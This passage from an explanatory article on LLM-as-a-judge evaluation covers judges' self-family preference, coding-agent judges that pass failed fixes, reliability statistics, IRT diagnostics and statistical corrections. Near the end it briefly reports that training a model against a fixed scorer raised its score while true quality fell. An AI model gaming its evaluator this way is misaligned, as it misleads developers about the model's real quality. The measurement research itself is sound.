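| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

(Differences may not match because of rounding. The obvious measure for Llama and Gemma comes from the rounded support figures.)

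The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own model families by the same amount, although on the obvious measure Qwen's judge looked strongly biased and Yi's looked unbiased. Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid its judge's preference.

Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgements. Two annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, for 266 of 400 pairs. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model hardly changed the family effect. Because the annotators disagreed so often, small differences in quality could still explain part of the effect.

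Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family as to other text. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, but that doesn't prove that familiarity causes higher ratings, since text from the same family is similar in other ways too.

The true family preference could be larger than the table suggests. In 55.4% of cases, the winner changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them.

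### Matching on test results

Software offers a better matching variable than human ratings because developers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used 35 coding agents, which are language models set up to fix software faults. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 faults, and automated tests determined whether each fix worked. Three LLM judges saw the description of the fault and the proposed fix, but not the test results.

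Li compared fixes that addressed the same fault and had the same test result. All three judges' verdicts still depended on which agent had written the fix. The judges passed failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, as happened with model A's wrong answers in the worked example. Li then tested eight agents built on different software. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to pass its failed fixes averaged 0.94.

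One possible reason is that a capable agent's failures look more professional. They might also be closer to working. If so, "failed" is too broad a category for a fair match, like an ability band that contains both weak and middling pupils. But if the judge only has to decide whether the fault is fixed, it should still fail a near miss.

These errors could affect decisions about which version to release. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions using each of the three judges. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the test results did not establish. The judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, so the correlations again did not reveal these errors.

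An automatic check can also miss part of what it is meant to measure. In simulated customer service, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's automatic reward did not count. Whether that judge was wrong depends on whether the procedure matters. Software tests can also accept faulty programs or reject good ones. People had not yet independently reviewed Li's results.

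### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

Some developers without trusted labels use reliability statistics from educational testing that don't require them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of these statistics on answers to science questions. Zhu built each answer from chosen points on a checklist of ten, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained.

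KR-20 is a version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of checklist points, $p_j$ the share of answers that get credit for point $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the total scores. The value is high when answers that get credit for one point tend to get credit for the others.

KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have looked no more reliable than one that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. When the answers are about equally good, KR-20 is low even for an excellent judge.

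The *dependability index*, one of the other two statistics, is a ratio based on squared distances from the pass mark. At pass marks of four to seven points, it was between 0.54 and 0.68 for the perfect verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often a judge correctly passes or fails an answer. Neither does the other statistic, although both look like estimates of it.

*Livingston–Lewis accuracy* treats the ten points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often the result would match the full pool's result. With a pass mark of five, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the perfect verdicts. The judge's actual accuracy was 0.93.

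Because correct verdicts were available, simple error rates were more useful. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. These rates may not apply elsewhere, since Zhu used one judge and only 180 usable answers to 13 questions.

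### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates a person's ability together with the properties of the test questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the answer in the place of the person and the wording of the judge's instructions in the place of the question. They gave seven judges the original instructions and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their model is

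$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where $Y_{pj}$ is the rating that answer $j$ gets under wording $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the answer's quality. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a rating of $k$ or more becomes more likely than not. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ determines how sharply ratings respond to quality. If a typing error changes the thresholds, the judge is sensitive to wording.

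No judge met the researchers' standards for every kind of rating. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of summary fluency were stable, while those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini were ten times as variable on the researchers' measure.

Choi and colleagues also calculate each judge's reliability, the share of variation in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error. They interpret a value below 0.7 as a fundamental limitation of the judge. Zhu objects that this value also depends on how much the answers differ. When the seven judges rated whether replies in a conversation were understandable, their reliabilities were only 0.34 to 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a good judge would have had little to distinguish.

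This method can't detect self-preference either. If a judge adds half a point to its own answers under every wording, the model attributes the extra half point to the answers' quality, because all the wordings share one estimate of quality. Many-facet Rasch analysis fails in the same way when every human rater penalises an accent.

Estimating a human standard separately from LLM ratings can help, because it keeps biases that the LLMs share out of the human estimates. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this by fitting one Rasch model to human ratings of summaries and another to LLM ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fits many-facet Rasch models to nine LLMs' ratings of hate speech. The LLMs differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how their ratings depended on the group a comment targeted.

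### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

A developer who can afford some trusted labels can correct a judge's average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge passes, $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that it passes, and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. For model A in the worked example, these are 0.69, 0.95 and 0.70. The formula gives 0.39/0.65, or 0.60, which is A's true accuracy.

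Suppose the developer has labels only for model B and assumes that the judge treats A the same way. For B, $q_0$ is 0.80, so the formula gives A an accuracy of 0.49/0.75, or 65%. The estimated gap between the models becomes 25 points. The true gap is 20 and the uncorrected gap was 19, so the correction increases the error from 1 point to 5.

Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. When Li corrected new coding agents' results with error rates from their predecessors, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

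Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but both LLM judges scored it lower than Qwen. Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 21.8 points. Family preference can't explain the Gemma 4 result, since Gemma 4 is from the same family as Gemma 3.

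The alternative is *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled answers, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the judge passes answer $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y_j$ is the trusted label. For model A, the average error is 0.09 and the corrected accuracy is again 0.60. The labelled answers have to come from the model under evaluation.

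In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version of this method with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead under both judges, but its estimate of the lead, 13 to 15 points, was too high. The judges could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, and no correction can fully make up for that.

The savings in labelling may also be modest. With 100 labels for model A and thousands of other answers that only the judge has marked, the corrected accuracy would have a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 10 from the labels alone. With 15 labels, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets as a minimum, the margin would be about 19 points. In Li's data, adding a judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for a comparison between two versions by only 5%.

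Checking whether a judge treats two models alike takes many more labels than correcting one average. If a judge passes 30% of model A's wrong answers and 20% of model B's, an auditor would need about 290 wrong answers from each model to detect the difference reliably. Finding that many from A would mean labelling about 725 of its answers.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, before using the same correction for more than one model. This check can be falsely reassuring. On maths questions, the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between them, even though they were almost equally accurate.

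*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects individual verdicts instead of averages. It adjusts the judge's stated probabilities so that, within each group of answers, when the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 70% of the time. This reduced the judges' errors both for groups named in advance and for other groups. The method corresponds to sufficiency, the definition under which equal machine scores mean equal ability. When models differ in quality, a judge corrected this way may still treat their equally good answers differently.

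### Where the analogy with speaking tests fails

Matching is easier for LLM judges than for speech scorers because a program can check the answers to many language-model tasks, but no program can establish how well someone speaks English. However, developers need judges most for essays, advice and conversation, where no such check exists and responses must again be matched using ratings from people or another model.

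An auditor of an LLM judge can also produce new evidence as needed, using a program to rewrite model B's answer in model A's style or generate a thousand more answers overnight. But a thousand answers from one model are like a thousand recordings of one speaker. They can show how the judge treats that model but reveal little about how it treats other models in its family, much as four Vietnamese speakers can't represent everyone with a Vietnamese accent.

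Model families also change much faster than accents. A test provider can collect recordings from Korean speakers for ten years and still apply the results to the next candidate. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may make different mistakes. Some developers regularly give a judge the same set of old, labelled answers to check that its verdicts haven't changed. Li points out that this can't reveal errors the judge makes only on a new model's answers.

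Some PTE candidates imitate a British accent to suit the machine that scores them. Developers can tailor a model to an LLM judge on a much larger scale, by training it on millions of the judge's scores. Li cites research in which training against a fixed scoring model kept raising the score after true quality had begun to fall.

If training raised the share of model A's wrong answers that the judge passes from 30% to 60%, the judge would pass 81 of A's answers instead of 69, even though A still got only 60 right. The developer could discover this only with fresh labels or a judge not used in the training.

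Bias in speech scoring also harms people more directly, since a speaker whom a machine marks down for an accent may lose a university place or a visa. Dropping two places in a ranking does no comparable harm to a model, though people may suffer indirectly if a hospital chooses a worse model because of the ranking.

It is good practice to correct an LLM judge's scores separately for each model, because the aim is an accurate average for that model. Doing the same for each first language in speech scoring would be unacceptable because it would give two people different scores for identical recordings, as the per-language speech scorers did.
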